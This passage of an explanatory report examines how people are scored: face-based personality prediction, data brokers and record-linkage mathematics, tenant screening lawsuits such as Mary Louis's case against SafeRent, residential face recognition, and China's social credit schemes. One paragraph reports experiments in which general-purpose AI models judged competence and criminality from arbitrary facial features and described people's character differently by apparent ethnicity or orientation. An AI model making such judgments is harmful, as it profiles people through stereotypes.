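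Kachur and colleagues had less control over their pictures. They asked volunteers for a neutral expression and no make-up, but they concede that they cannot separate facial features from the choices people make in taking and sharing photographs. Those choices are also informative. *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017) uses 11,736 profile pictures from people who had taken a personality test. A review, *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), reports that extroverts tended to choose warm colours and neurotic people indoor scenes, and that such visual features classified each trait correctly about 60% of the time. This is close to the face software's result, although the two measures are not identical.

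Guenzel and colleagues compared scores from two photos of each of 273 graduates, one from LinkedIn and one from a student directory, with the directory photo taken eight years earlier on average. The two scores were fairly similar. Defenders can point to this consistency, which makes it unlikely that the scores depend mainly on the lighting on one particular day. But the consistency could also come from people keeping their posing habits, or from lasting features such as skin tone that can affect a score without indicating anything about character.

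Genes and hormones influence both faces and behaviour, so a biological link between the two is also possible. Faces do carry some information about the body. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Researchers developed an AI tool that predicts cancer survival odds*, describes software that estimates patients' biological age and risk of death from their photographs. But ageing visibly changes a face, and there is no comparable link between the shape of a person's jaw and their honesty. Earlier studies had linked the ratio of a face's width to its height with aggression and risk-taking, but *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies* (2024), also by Kosinski, found no such link with people's descriptions of themselves. Its first study had 1,692 participants.

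General-purpose AI models also judge people from their faces, even though nobody has trained them to predict those people's behaviour. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reports on experiments in which such models judged competence and likely criminality from arbitrary features, as people do. For *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers had models alter AI-generated faces to suggest a different ethnicity or sexual orientation. The models then described the same underlying person's character differently. Those descriptions probably come from stereotypes in the training data.

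Dolan also writes that facial structure provides no real information about character. This may be right about bone structure, but photographs do seem to carry a weak signal from some source. The source matters to a user because a signal from posing or grooming can disappear when the camera changes or people learn what raises their scores. In *Facial Analysis AI as Social Pseudotechnology*, Seppälä and Hirvonen (2026) propose a definition under which a tool can beat chance and still be a pseudotechnology if there is no good reason to think it works through the features its makers claim.

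### Would it be fair to act on the score?

Companies have already sold products of this kind. Andrews and colleagues mention one, marketed to defence contractors, that supposedly detects paedophilia, terrorism and bingo playing. Guenzel and colleagues quote the recruitment company HireVue promising "excellent insight" into personality from video interviews, though it has since dropped facial analysis. Their 2026 paper refers to growing use of face-based personality scores in industry screening, but its summary names no companies.

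The best argument for using such scores is that employers judge faces anyway. Chicago Booth's *Why reading faces is a dangerous game* describes how people judge faces immediately, preferring masculine ones for security guards and trustworthy-looking ones for babysitters. Software would at least apply the same rule to everyone, and an auditor could test it. Applicants can also fake a personality questionnaire more easily than a face. Guenzel and colleagues add that a developer could adjust the software to produce equal outcomes across racial groups, which few interviewers could promise.

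They nevertheless say their research is not an argument for using the method in hiring, and call it statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". Their hardest case is an employer choosing among white men. Equal outcomes between groups would not help a candidate whom the employer rejects for the shape of his face. He also has less reason to become more conscientious if the change will never show in a photograph. Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions, told Chicago Booth that profiling job candidates this way is ethically problematic.

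The prediction may also partly reflect how other people treat a face. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) notes that the traits people see in someone may not match that person's real ones, but strongly affect how others behave towards them. Suppose that managers promote men who look confident. A model trained on careers will accurately predict success for men with such faces, but only because of the managers' prejudice, and an employer who relies on it will promote more of the same men. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) avoids this confusion by presenting its face-only model as a predictor of the personality others perceive.

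Job interviewers make different mistakes, so a candidate who does badly with one may do well with the next, and can try to change an interviewer's mind. If many employers bought the same face-scoring software, the same face would get much the same score from all of them. The woman at the flat viewing could prove that the eviction lawsuit involved somebody else, but she would find it much harder to prove that she is more conscientious than her score suggests.

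## How is a name turned into a score?

Most scores about people come from records rather than faces. Data brokers supply many of these records, and people-search sites sell reports on named individuals to anyone who pays. Some of these companies also compute a score and leave the customer to act on it.

### Where the records come from

In the United States, brokers can collect court files, property registers and voter rolls from public offices. Credit bureaus hold records of debts and repayments, which they may sell only for purposes that credit-reporting law allows. Brokers also get data from websites and phone apps, from what people post about themselves on social media, and by buying it from one another. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) say that a broker may offer more than 10,000 types of data. They studied the 522 brokers registered in California,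 96% of which had told the state that the main US credit-reporting law did not cover them.

General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers without the customers' consent, a practice that became public in 2024. The brokers turned the data into risk scores for car insurers, which then refused cover to some drivers and charged others more. Under a settlement, General Motors cannot sell individual customers' data for five years.

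Radaris is a typical people-search business. Krebs on Security's *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris* (2024) describes how its reports use public and court documents to list someone's past addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, along with contact details for their relatives. Getting removed can be difficult. Gueorguieva and colleagues tried the request pages of 250 brokers and found that 43% made it impossible to use every privacy right California grants. In 2026, New Jersey courts transferred 15 Radaris-linked domains to a privacy company after lawsuits alleged the sites had ignored removal demands. Novaknown's *Radaris Lost 15 Domains. Your Profile May Still Be There* (2026) reports that Radaris.net was still publishing profiles that September.

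The records contain mistakes, and brokers introduce some of them. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared sale prices from two property data brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, with official records of house sales in Cook County, Illinois. For 1–2% of the sales that could be matched, the broker's price was wrong by more than 5%. Half of ATTOM's wrong prices were exactly two-thirds of the true price. When a broker has no sale price, it may work one out from the tax on the sale. If it uses the wrong town's tax rate, or confuses the buyer's share of the tax with the seller's, it gets an exact fraction or multiple of the real price. The typical error was hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough to distort an estimate of the owner's wealth.

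Criminal records seem to be much worse. *The problem with criminal records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2023) compared private background checks on 101 people with official state reports. Checks from a regulated company, of the kind that employers and landlords use, wrongly listed at least one charge for 60% of participants. For checks from an unregulated provider, such as a people-search site, the figure was 50%. According to the University of Maryland, the checks also missed at least one real charge for about 90% of participants. Nearly everyone in the sample must therefore have had a criminal record, so the study doesn't show how often checks wrongly list a charge for someone with a clean record.

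Brokers also sell guesses about people. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher requested their own data from brokers, and 22 brokers sent some. Two had wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. Another sent the researcher's car insurance details along with sensitive information about other people.

### How record linkage works

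Records from different sources rarely share an identification number, so brokers usually have to link them by names, dates and addresses. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, Newcombe and colleagues published the first automatic method in 1959. They linked Canadian birth records to marriage records and found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were wrong. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the approach into a general theory, which is still standard.

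The Fellegi–Sunter method uses two probabilities for each field, such as surname or birth date. The first, $m$, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people move and change their names, and clerks make typing errors. The second, $u$, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different people. Dividing $m$ by $u$ shows how strongly an agreement favours a match. The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide from the UK government, gives a formula that can be written as

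$$\text{odds of a match} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{m_1}{u_1} \times \frac{m_2}{u_2} \times \cdots$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance that two records match before anyone compares their fields.

Suppose that a broker has someone's name and birth date and looks for them in a file of 100 million people, in which they appear once. One person in 10,000 shares the name, one in 25,000 shares the birth date, and the file has each of these right 95% of the time. A stranger agrees on both about once in 250 million, so the file should contain about 0.4 such strangers. The right record agrees on both with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. The odds are therefore

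$$\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{0.95}{1/10{,}000} \times \frac{0.95}{1/25{,}000} \approx 2.3$$

Odds of 2.3 to 1 mean a probability of about 69%, so nearly a third of the records that agree on both name and birth date would belong to someone else.

Small changes to the example make a large difference. The table adds a county. One person in 300 shares it, and the file records it correctly 80% of the time.

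| Evidence | Odds that the record is the right one | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Name and birth date agree | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| Name, birth date and county agree | 540 to 1 | 99.8% |
| Name and birth date agree, county differs | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| Name and birth date agree, but there is only a 10% chance that the person is in the file | 0.23 to 1 | 18% |
| Name agrees, birth date unknown | 1 to 10,500 | 0.01% |

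The 18% figure matters for court records because most people have never faced an eviction suit, so there may be no correct match to find, as with a face search. The last row is closest to a name search that follows a face search, since a newspaper caption seldom gives a birth date. Searching only one city helps, but a city of a million people would still have about 100 with the same name. The eviction suit in the invented flat viewing was therefore weak evidence about the woman at the door, even before considering its outcome, because it may have involved someone else with her name.

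Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds. Software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person for review. A 69% match would be a natural case for review, but a company selling instant reports has little time to do it.

The formula also assumes that agreements on different fields are independent, which often isn't true. First names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same first name are more likely to be close in age. A father and son may share both a name and an address. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* reports that the method can still work well when the fields distinguish people clearly, but works less well when they don't.

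The UK Ministry of Justice uses the method to link people's records across courts, prisons and probation. The ministry's *Splink Master Record* says that most matching is automatic and that staff can override links they find to be wrong. It also says that accuracy is hard to measure because a human reviewer can't be sure whether two records match.

Bad matching also affects people who want brokers to delete their records. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested companies that search brokers' databases for a customer's records and request their removal. When 25 customers checked the records these services had found, only 41.1% were about them, 30.7% were not, and the customers were unsure about the rest. Most participants in the wider study were students, and the result reflects the services' matching rather than the brokers'.

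In California, a single deletion request now goes to more than 600 data brokers. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* reports that over 450,000 people had used it by about August 2026. Each broker has to match the request to its own records, and CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) warns that the results depend on which details the person supplied and which the broker holds.

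### How records become a number

The simplest score is a total of points that somebody has chosen. The woman's 41 could have come from a rule that starts everyone at 70, adds 6 for her estimated income and subtracts 35 for an eviction suit. Without the other woman's suit, she would have scored 76. A rule like this is easy to explain and check, but the points may reflect only the opinion of whoever set them.

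A trained model takes its weights from past cases instead. The developer collects records of people whose outcome is known, such as borrowers who did or didn't repay, and fits a formula to them. A common choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{bad outcome}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\cdots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Each $x$ is a fact from the file and each $b$ is a weight. If $b_0$ is −2.2 and an eviction suit adds 1.5, the suit raises the predicted risk from 10% to 33%. The developer can then convert this risk to a grade or a score out of 100.

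Developers can test a trained model on people who were not in its training data, which is an advantage over hand-set points. The test is incomplete, though, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

The choice of which outcome to predict can matter more than the formula. A landlord wants to know who will pay the rent, but court records show only whom landlords have sued. A model trained to predict lawsuits may therefore give worse scores to tenants in areas where landlords sue readily, even if those tenants pay as reliably as anyone else.

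In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a case of this kind in US health care. Hospitals were choosing patients for extra help using software that scored them on predicted costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs well, so testing only its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem.

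### How errors combine

Suppose that a face search finds the right person 95% of the time, linkage finds the right record 95% of the time, and what the record says is accurate 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance that all three steps are right is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.81$$

About one score in five would then be based on at least one mistake. Some would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, but others could decide the outcome.

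Assuming independence makes little difference to this figure. If no two errors ever affected the same person, 80% of cases would be right (100% − 5% − 5% − 10%). If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 90% would be right. The accuracy of each step matters more. Replacing the second 95% with the 69% from the linkage example lowers the total to 59%. A file also usually contains several records. If each of ten records is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%, again assuming independence.

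Independence matters much more to someone who tries to check a record by buying a second report. Smith and colleagues found that ATTOM and Cotality made identical errors about the same sales more often than not. A letting agent who sees the same fact in two reports may therefore be reassured by a mistake that both brokers made.

### Reputation and trust scores

MyLife came close to selling a general score for character. Its website showed a "Reputation Score" for people visitors looked up, and its advertisements claimed that reputation mattered more than credit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Other Equitable Relief, and Civil Penalties* (2020) objected mainly to what appeared alongside the score. Free previews suggested that people might have arrest or sex-offence records even when they had none, and visitors had to subscribe to find out. MyLife had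 promoted its reports for decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The complaint alleged that MyLife had no procedures for making the reports accurate or checking why subscribers wanted them.

MyLife and its founder, Jeffrey Tinsley, agreed in a December 2021 settlement to pay $21 million and accepted a ban on deceptive marketing of subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels, according to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2021). Redact's *MyLife*, a profile from a company that sells removal services, points out that the case was not about the score. The settlement also did not resolve whether credit-reporting law applied to MyLife.

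MyLife still offered the score in September 2026, when Subia's *MyLife Opt-Out Guide* described it as drawing on background details, social media posts and personal reviews. The score runs from 1 to 5, and Surfshark notes that MyLife keeps the calculation secret. The company's description, as quoted in the complaint, lists the score's inputs but no behaviour that it is supposed to predict, so it is hard to define a wrong score, let alone test for one.

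Spokeo, another people-search company, sells profiles rather than a reputation score. Thomas Robins, whose lawsuit against it reached the US Supreme Court in 2016, said his profile wrongly described him as married, well off and holding a graduate degree. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reports a preliminary deal with people from nine states who objected to Spokeo using their details in previews to sell subscriptions. Spokeo and other people-search companies have also sued Connecticut's attorney general over a law that lets people delete their profiles. According to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*, they argue that the law singles out companies for publishing material that is already public. This argument is similar to the "knock-down" argument Nissenbaum described.

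Online platforms score their users mainly to prevent fraud and damage. Airbnb has said it scores every reservation for risk before confirming it. It also holds a patent on judging people's trustworthiness from what they post online, including signs of traits such as narcissism, though it might not use the method. Sift sells fraud scores to online businesses. A *New York Times* reporter who requested her Sift file in 2019 received more than 400 pages, including messages she had sent to Airbnb hosts. Platforms can at least compare these scores with later fraud or damage, but outsiders rarely see the results.

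In 2018, Predictim, a Californian start-up, scanned babysitters' social media posts and rated the sitters from 1 to 5 for risks such as drug abuse, bullying and a bad attitude. Facebook and Twitter restricted its access to their data, and the company halted its launch within weeks of the first press coverage. It published no evidence that sitters with poor ratings treated children any worse.

Social media checks on job applicants have lasted longer. In a study published in 2016 by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, recruiters rated the Facebook profiles of students who were applying for jobs. The researchers later compared these ratings with supervisors' evaluations of the students' work. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to −0.04, so a better rating did not go with better performance. The ratings also did not predict who would leave the job, and they tended to favour women and white applicants.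 Software trained on actual job performance might do better than the recruiters, but to show this, its developer would also need to compare its scores with how people later performed in their jobs.

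## What do tenant screening scores do to renters?

American landlords routinely buy a tenant screening report on each applicant, often with a score or a recommendation. Screening companies link records to the applicant and score the applicant, and the landlord acts on the result. The companies normally use records rather than faces, because applicants give their names.

### From application form to refusal

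An applicant usually gives a full name, date of birth, Social Security number and past addresses, and often pays for the screening. The landlord passes these details to a screening company, which requests a credit file and searches court records for evictions and crimes. Court records rarely include a Social Security number, so this search depends on record linkage.

SafeRent, one of the larger companies, computes a score between 200 and 800, where higher is better. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023), a federal court ruling, describes how the product works according to the tenants who sued over it. The score combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and evictions, weighted by how well each predicts "lease performance". The landlord picks a minimum score and can also set a range for accepting applicants with conditions. The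 software compares the applicant's score with these settings and returns "accept", "decline" or "conditional".

Landlords can't change the formula, and SafeRent doesn't tell them the weights, so they choose a minimum score without knowing how the company calculates it. If they reject an applicant because of the report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to tell the applicant and name the company that supplied it.

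### Mary Louis's application

Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in the Granada Highlands complex in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a subsidy for low-income tenants that goes straight to the landlord, and it covered about 69% of her rent. SafeRent's software gave her a score of 324, and the managers, Metropolitan Management Group, wanted at least 443. According to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), her 11-page report contained the recommendation "DECLINE" but no explanation of how the software had calculated the score or what it meant.

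Metropolitan emailed Louis that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. She appealed and sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*). Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result. Louis ended up in a more expensive flat with fewer amenities, in an area with more crime.

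Louis sued SafeRent and Metropolitan in 2022, together with another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, and a local charity. Her lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (2022) said the score counted debts that had nothing to do with renting and ignored the voucher. If the rent were $2,000 a month, a voucher like hers would pay $1,380, leaving her to pay $620. If she paid nothing for three months, the landlord would lose $1,860, compared with $6,000 for an unsubsidised tenant. A formula that leaves out the voucher treats these two tenants as equally risky. Voucher holders can still damage a flat or miss their share of the rent, but the voucher greatly reduces the landlord's likely loss.

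### Disparate impact and the company's defence

Nobody alleged that SafeRent's formula used race. The racial claim rested on disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The tenants pointed to credit scores from October 2021:

| Group | Median credit score | Share with a subprime score |
|---|---|---|
| White consumers | 725 | 18.3% |
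| Hispanic consumers | 661 | 31.5% |
| Black consumers | 612 | 45.1% |

A landlord who turned away everyone with a subprime score would refuse 451 of every 1,000 Black consumers and 183 of every 1,000 white ones.

Under federal housing rules, a tenant challenging a disparity like this must first show that the practice causes a discriminatory effect, or predictably will. Even then, the defendant can justify the practice by showing that it is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest, such as collecting rent. If the defendant succeeds, the tenant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. The tenant could propose a score that takes account of vouchers, for example. The voucher claim relied on Massachusetts law, which prohibits discrimination by source of income, because the federal Fair Housing Act does not list income as a protected characteristic.

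SafeRent and Metropolitan objected that the figures described credit scores in the general population. The figures did not show how many Black or Hispanic applicants SafeRent had scored badly or Metropolitan had refused, and credit history was only one of the score's inputs. The objection is statistically reasonable, although the tenants could hardly have had SafeRent's data before the case began.

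The company's other defence was that landlords decide. SafeRent (2023) argued in its brief that the Act does not apply to outside vendors "that do not make housing decisions". But Metropolitan had told Louis that the outside vendor had refused her and that Metropolitan could not change the result, so each company attributed the decision to the other.

In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims against both companies go ahead. Kelley reasoned that the Act prohibits anyone from making housing unavailable on the basis of race, and that a company with sole control over an unexplained score could plausibly be doing so. But Kelley was ruling on a motion to dismiss and had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, and nobody had yet proved that the scores were biased.

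The case against SafeRent ended in a settlement worth about $2.3 million, which the court approved in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not show landlords who use its "affordable" housing model a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers. eWeek reports that landlords must instead consider the applicant's whole rental history. An outside organisation must validate any new score for these applicants before SafeRent introduces it. SafeRent admitted no fault and said it settled to avoid the cost of defending the score.

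The settlement covered more than 400 renters. Its limits on scoring also help voucher holders elsewhere, but not low-income applicants without vouchers. A landlord can still read the credit file and refuse someone over an old credit card debt.

### CrimSAFE and who makes the decision

When SafeRent was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, it fought a longer case over CrimSAFE, its criminal record check. CrimSAFE searches records from more than 800 jurisdictions and flags any that meet the landlord's criteria. Landlords choose which offences matter, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. They also decide whether their staff see the full record or are told only that one exists.

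In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a bigger flat in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, could live with her. The building's managers, WinnResidential, checked him with CoreLogic's screening tool, CrimSAFE. It returned "Record(s) Found", and they refused him. Arroyo asked CoreLogic for his file. CoreLogic asked for a power of attorney, which Mikhail could no longer grant, and later for a court certificate with a visible seal, but her copies had no visible seal. In December she learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She got the charge dropped, and Mikhail moved in about 14 months after the refusal.

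CoreLogic won on appeal in February 2026. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with Arroyo that the Fair Housing Act does not exempt screening companies. But it held that a company is liable only if it directly caused the refusal, and that CoreLogic had not, because WinnResidential had chosen the search criteria, the wording on the report and the outcome. The court also reversed a lower court's finding that CoreLogic had broken credit-reporting law by making the file impossible to obtain.

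In its answer to Arroyo's earlier discrimination complaint, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The appeal court mentions this but still treats the landlord as the one in control.

The two cases are formally compatible. Kelley concerned untested allegations about a secret formula, while the Second Circuit had findings from a ten-day trial about a filter that landlords set up themselves. Kelley's court is also outside the Second Circuit, so the 2026 ruling does not bind it. Together, the cases give screening companies a reason to offer landlords more settings, since a vendor looks less responsible for a refusal when its customer has configured the software. Companies could add those settings without any landlord reviewing applicants more carefully.

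### What federal agencies have done since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withdrew much of its fair housing guidance that September, including documents on criminal records and source-of-income discrimination, according to *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* by NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for low-income housing. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

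HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its Fair Housing Act regulations on disparate impact, including the three-stage test. In August, HUD added its own rules for recipients of federal money to the proposal. The Fair Housing Act part was still not final at that point.

Tenants can still sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act itself allows disparate impact claims. HUD makes this point too, and argues that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so its regulations add little and judges should decide. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that judges would then have to decide without guidance from agency regulations. Different courts might well end up with different tests.

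I would expect the loss of federal help to matter more than the loss of the regulations.

In 2023 the Department of Justice supported Louis in *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, arguing in a filing that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies. A tenant bringing the same case now would probably have to rely on private lawyers or a state. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

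### Errors in the reports

Discrimination law doesn't help an applicant whose report is simply wrong. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, reviewed complaints about tenant screening from January 2019 to September 2022. The most common problem was incorrect information, with about 17,000 complaints. Renters described reports that included other people's records or eviction cases that courts had dismissed. The complaints don't show how often reports are wrong, because most renters with accurate reports don't write to a regulator and many renters with inaccurate reports never see them.

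In 2021, Adam Porton, Ashley Gromis and Matthew Desmond published a study of 3.6 million eviction court records from 12 states. On average, 22% of a state's records either left unclear how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. These problems were in the records before any screening company tried to match them to an applicant.

Matching records to applicants adds further errors. In 2018 the screening company RealPage paid $3 million to settle FTC allegations that its software required an exact match only on surname and accepted a rough match on first name, middle name or birth date. In 2023, TransUnion's rental screening business agreed to pay $15 million over allegations that it had reported sealed eviction cases and listed single cases more than once. A duplicate listing makes a tenant with one eviction case look to a landlord like a tenant with two.

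### How far do landlords defer to a score?

A landlord who read the whole report could catch some of these mistakes. In a survey experiment published in 2022, Wonyoung So showed landlords made-up screening reports and found that they tended to follow the score rather than work through the records behind it. Real decisions might be more careful, since the landlords in the survey had no rent to lose, or less careful, since a busy letting agent has more applications to get through.

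Screening also varies with the size of the landlord. Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed 157 landlords and property managers in four US cities for a study published in 2021. Larger companies relied on screening algorithms, while smaller landlords often went by gut feeling and sometimes visited applicants at home to see how they lived. Metropolitan's reply to Louis is an extreme example of relying on algorithms, because the company had a rule against overriding the score. Douglas, the other tenant in the case, had a different landlord, which accepted appeals and approved her after a housing group helped her challenge the refusal.

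This evidence complicates the CrimSAFE ruling. If most landlords follow the vendor's recommendations, its formula has much more influence over who gets a flat than the formal division of work suggests, even though landlords can legally ignore them. The Second Circuit was still right about who chose the settings.

### Do the scores predict anything?

Screening companies say that scores help landlords avoid the expense of unpaid rent and evictions, and that a formula treats applicants more consistently than a person would. The second claim has some support. After Minneapolis limited landlords' use of credit, eviction and criminal histories in 2020, Marina Gorzig and Deborah Rho sent landlords email enquiries under names that suggested different ethnic backgrounds. They found that discrimination against Black and Somali American men had increased. Landlords who could no longer check someone's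 record may have guessed at it from the name. The study measured replies to enquiries, not who got the flats, but it is a good reason not to assume that removing scores makes letting fairer.

Evidence for the first claim comes mostly from the companies that sell the scores. TransUnion advertises that its ResidentScore predicts evictions 15% better than an ordinary credit score, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the credit score identified 40 of every 100 tenants who were later evicted, a 15% improvement would mean identifying 46. The figure also doesn't measure how many reliable tenants landlords would turn away by using the score, and landlords, like lenders, can't learn that from the applicants they reject.

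Independent studies of commercial scores are hard to find. The evidence on criminal records is better. A 2019 Wilder Research study of about 10,500 households in Minnesota found that 11 of 15 categories of offence had no significant effect on whether a tenancy went badly. The other four raised the chance by 3 to 9 percentage points, and the effect faded after about two years for misdemeanours and five for felonies. The tenants all lived in affordable housing run by non-profit landlords who had already accepted them, so the results may not apply to all renters, but they give little support for searching criminal records as far back as 99 years.

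A score based on past evictions and unpaid bills probably predicts missed rent to some degree. It is less clear whether it does so for people like Louis, whose rent came mainly from the government and who had an excellent rental record. SafeRent might have had figures on this, but because it settled, it never had to defend them in court.

### Face recognition in residential buildings

Landlords use face recognition separately from tenant screening, to control who enters a building or to watch who is in it. An entry system captures a face, identifies the person and opens the door. Knickerbocker Village, a complex of about 1,600 flats in Manhattan, installed one more than a decade ago, and some residents complained that it often failed to recognise them.

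The best-known dispute began in 2018 at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised complex of about 700 flats in Brooklyn. The landlord, Nelson Management, asked the state housing regulator for permission to replace key fobs with face recognition. More than 130 tenants filed a formal objection. Most residents were Black women, for whom many algorithms made more errors. Tenants also feared that the landlord would use a log of their movements to find reasons to evict them. When some tenants handed out leaflets in the lobby, management sent them a warning that included security camera pictures of them. Nelson dropped the plan in November 2019.

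Both fears were reasonable. With 2,000 residents in the gallery and a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger would get in about once in 500 attempts. If the rate were 100 times higher for people who resembled most of the residents, such a stranger would get in about once in five or six attempts. A better algorithm would fix this but also make the log of residents' movements more accurate.

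Some public housing authorities have used cameras for more than controlling entry. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that cameras in Scott County, Virginia, scanned the face of everyone who passed to find people barred from public housing. This watchlist check adds a list status to the capture and identify steps. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the housing authority used software without face recognition to search video for movement near the doors of tenants suspected of having too many overnight guests. HUD said that year that new safety grants could not pay for face recognition, although housing authorities could still buy it with other money.

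A New York City law passed in 2021 requires landlords to get a tenant's consent before collecting biometric data for an entry system, and limits how long they can keep records of who came in. Members of Congress have introduced bills since 2019 to ban face recognition in federally subsidised housing, but none has passed.

There are no documented cases of landlords combining face data with tenant screening scores. Some online letting services compare an applicant's selfie with their photo ID, but only to verify their identity. Camera footage could still affect a score indirectly. If a landlord uses it to bring an eviction case, the case goes into the court records, where the next landlord's screening company can find it.

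## What did China's social credit pilots score?

In a small number of Chinese cities, the local government wrote the scoring rules, collected the records, calculated the scores and gave out the rewards and penalties. It therefore performed the link, score and act steps itself, whereas an American landlord buys a score from one company and decides what to do with it. Most residents barely noticed the scoring. China's courts have restricted people far more through a separate list of those who disobey judgments, which does not use points.

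### Four systems under one name

*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI on a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, divides "social credit" into four types of system.

| System | Who runs it | What goes in | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and government agencies | Serious breaches of the law, mostly unpaid court judgments | Limits on travel, spending and jobs |
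| Financial credit reports | The state | Loans and repayments | Lending decisions |
| Commercial scores, such as Zhima Credit | Technology companies | Payments and other consumer behaviour | Perks such as waived deposits |
| City point systems | City governments | Official records and reports by local staff | Perks and, in some cities, restrictions |

China has no single national score for individuals. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS, explains that the original plan did not include one and that officials concentrated on files recording whether people and companies obey the law. SCCEI counted only 19 cities with a point system, out of about 330. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports that the system was still fragmented in October 2026, when the legal scholar Lin Jianxing published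 a study of social ratings.

Zhima Credit, or Sesame Credit in English, is an optional feature of the payment app Alipay. *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (Mistreanu, 2018) describes a score that drew on users' spending and their friends on the app. In 2015, Zhima Credit's technology director said that buying nappies would count as responsible behaviour and that hours of video games could count against a user. By 2018, its general manager denied that Zhima Credit tried to measure character or honesty, and said it gave the government data only with users' consent.

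Zhima still had links to the state. It used the courts' public blacklist, and its owner had signed an agreement with the city of Rongcheng that let residents with a high Zhima score borrow library books or rent bikes without a deposit. MERICS says the authorities eventually excluded technology companies from the official system, partly for fear of a backlash.

### Meritown's 389 rules

Liu and Rona-Tas studied the city scheme that tracked the widest range of behaviour. It covers a county-level city of about a million people in north-east China, which they call Meritown to keep it anonymous. They analysed its 2019 scoring regulation and 45 related documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022.

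Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which is grade A on an eight-grade scale from AAA to D. Of the 389 rules, 124 reward behaviour and 265 punish it. Banks and agencies such as the traffic police supply some of the data. Staff of village and residential committees report everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of their rubbish. People with an AAA get perks such as cheaper heating, while those with a D face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

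The city files all this under each person's national ID number, so it avoids most of the guesswork American data brokers face when they match records to people by name and birth date. But the city can't use the ID number to check whether a committee member reported a neighbour fairly.

The score itself is simple addition:

$$\text{score} = 1000 + \text{points earned} - \text{points lost}$$

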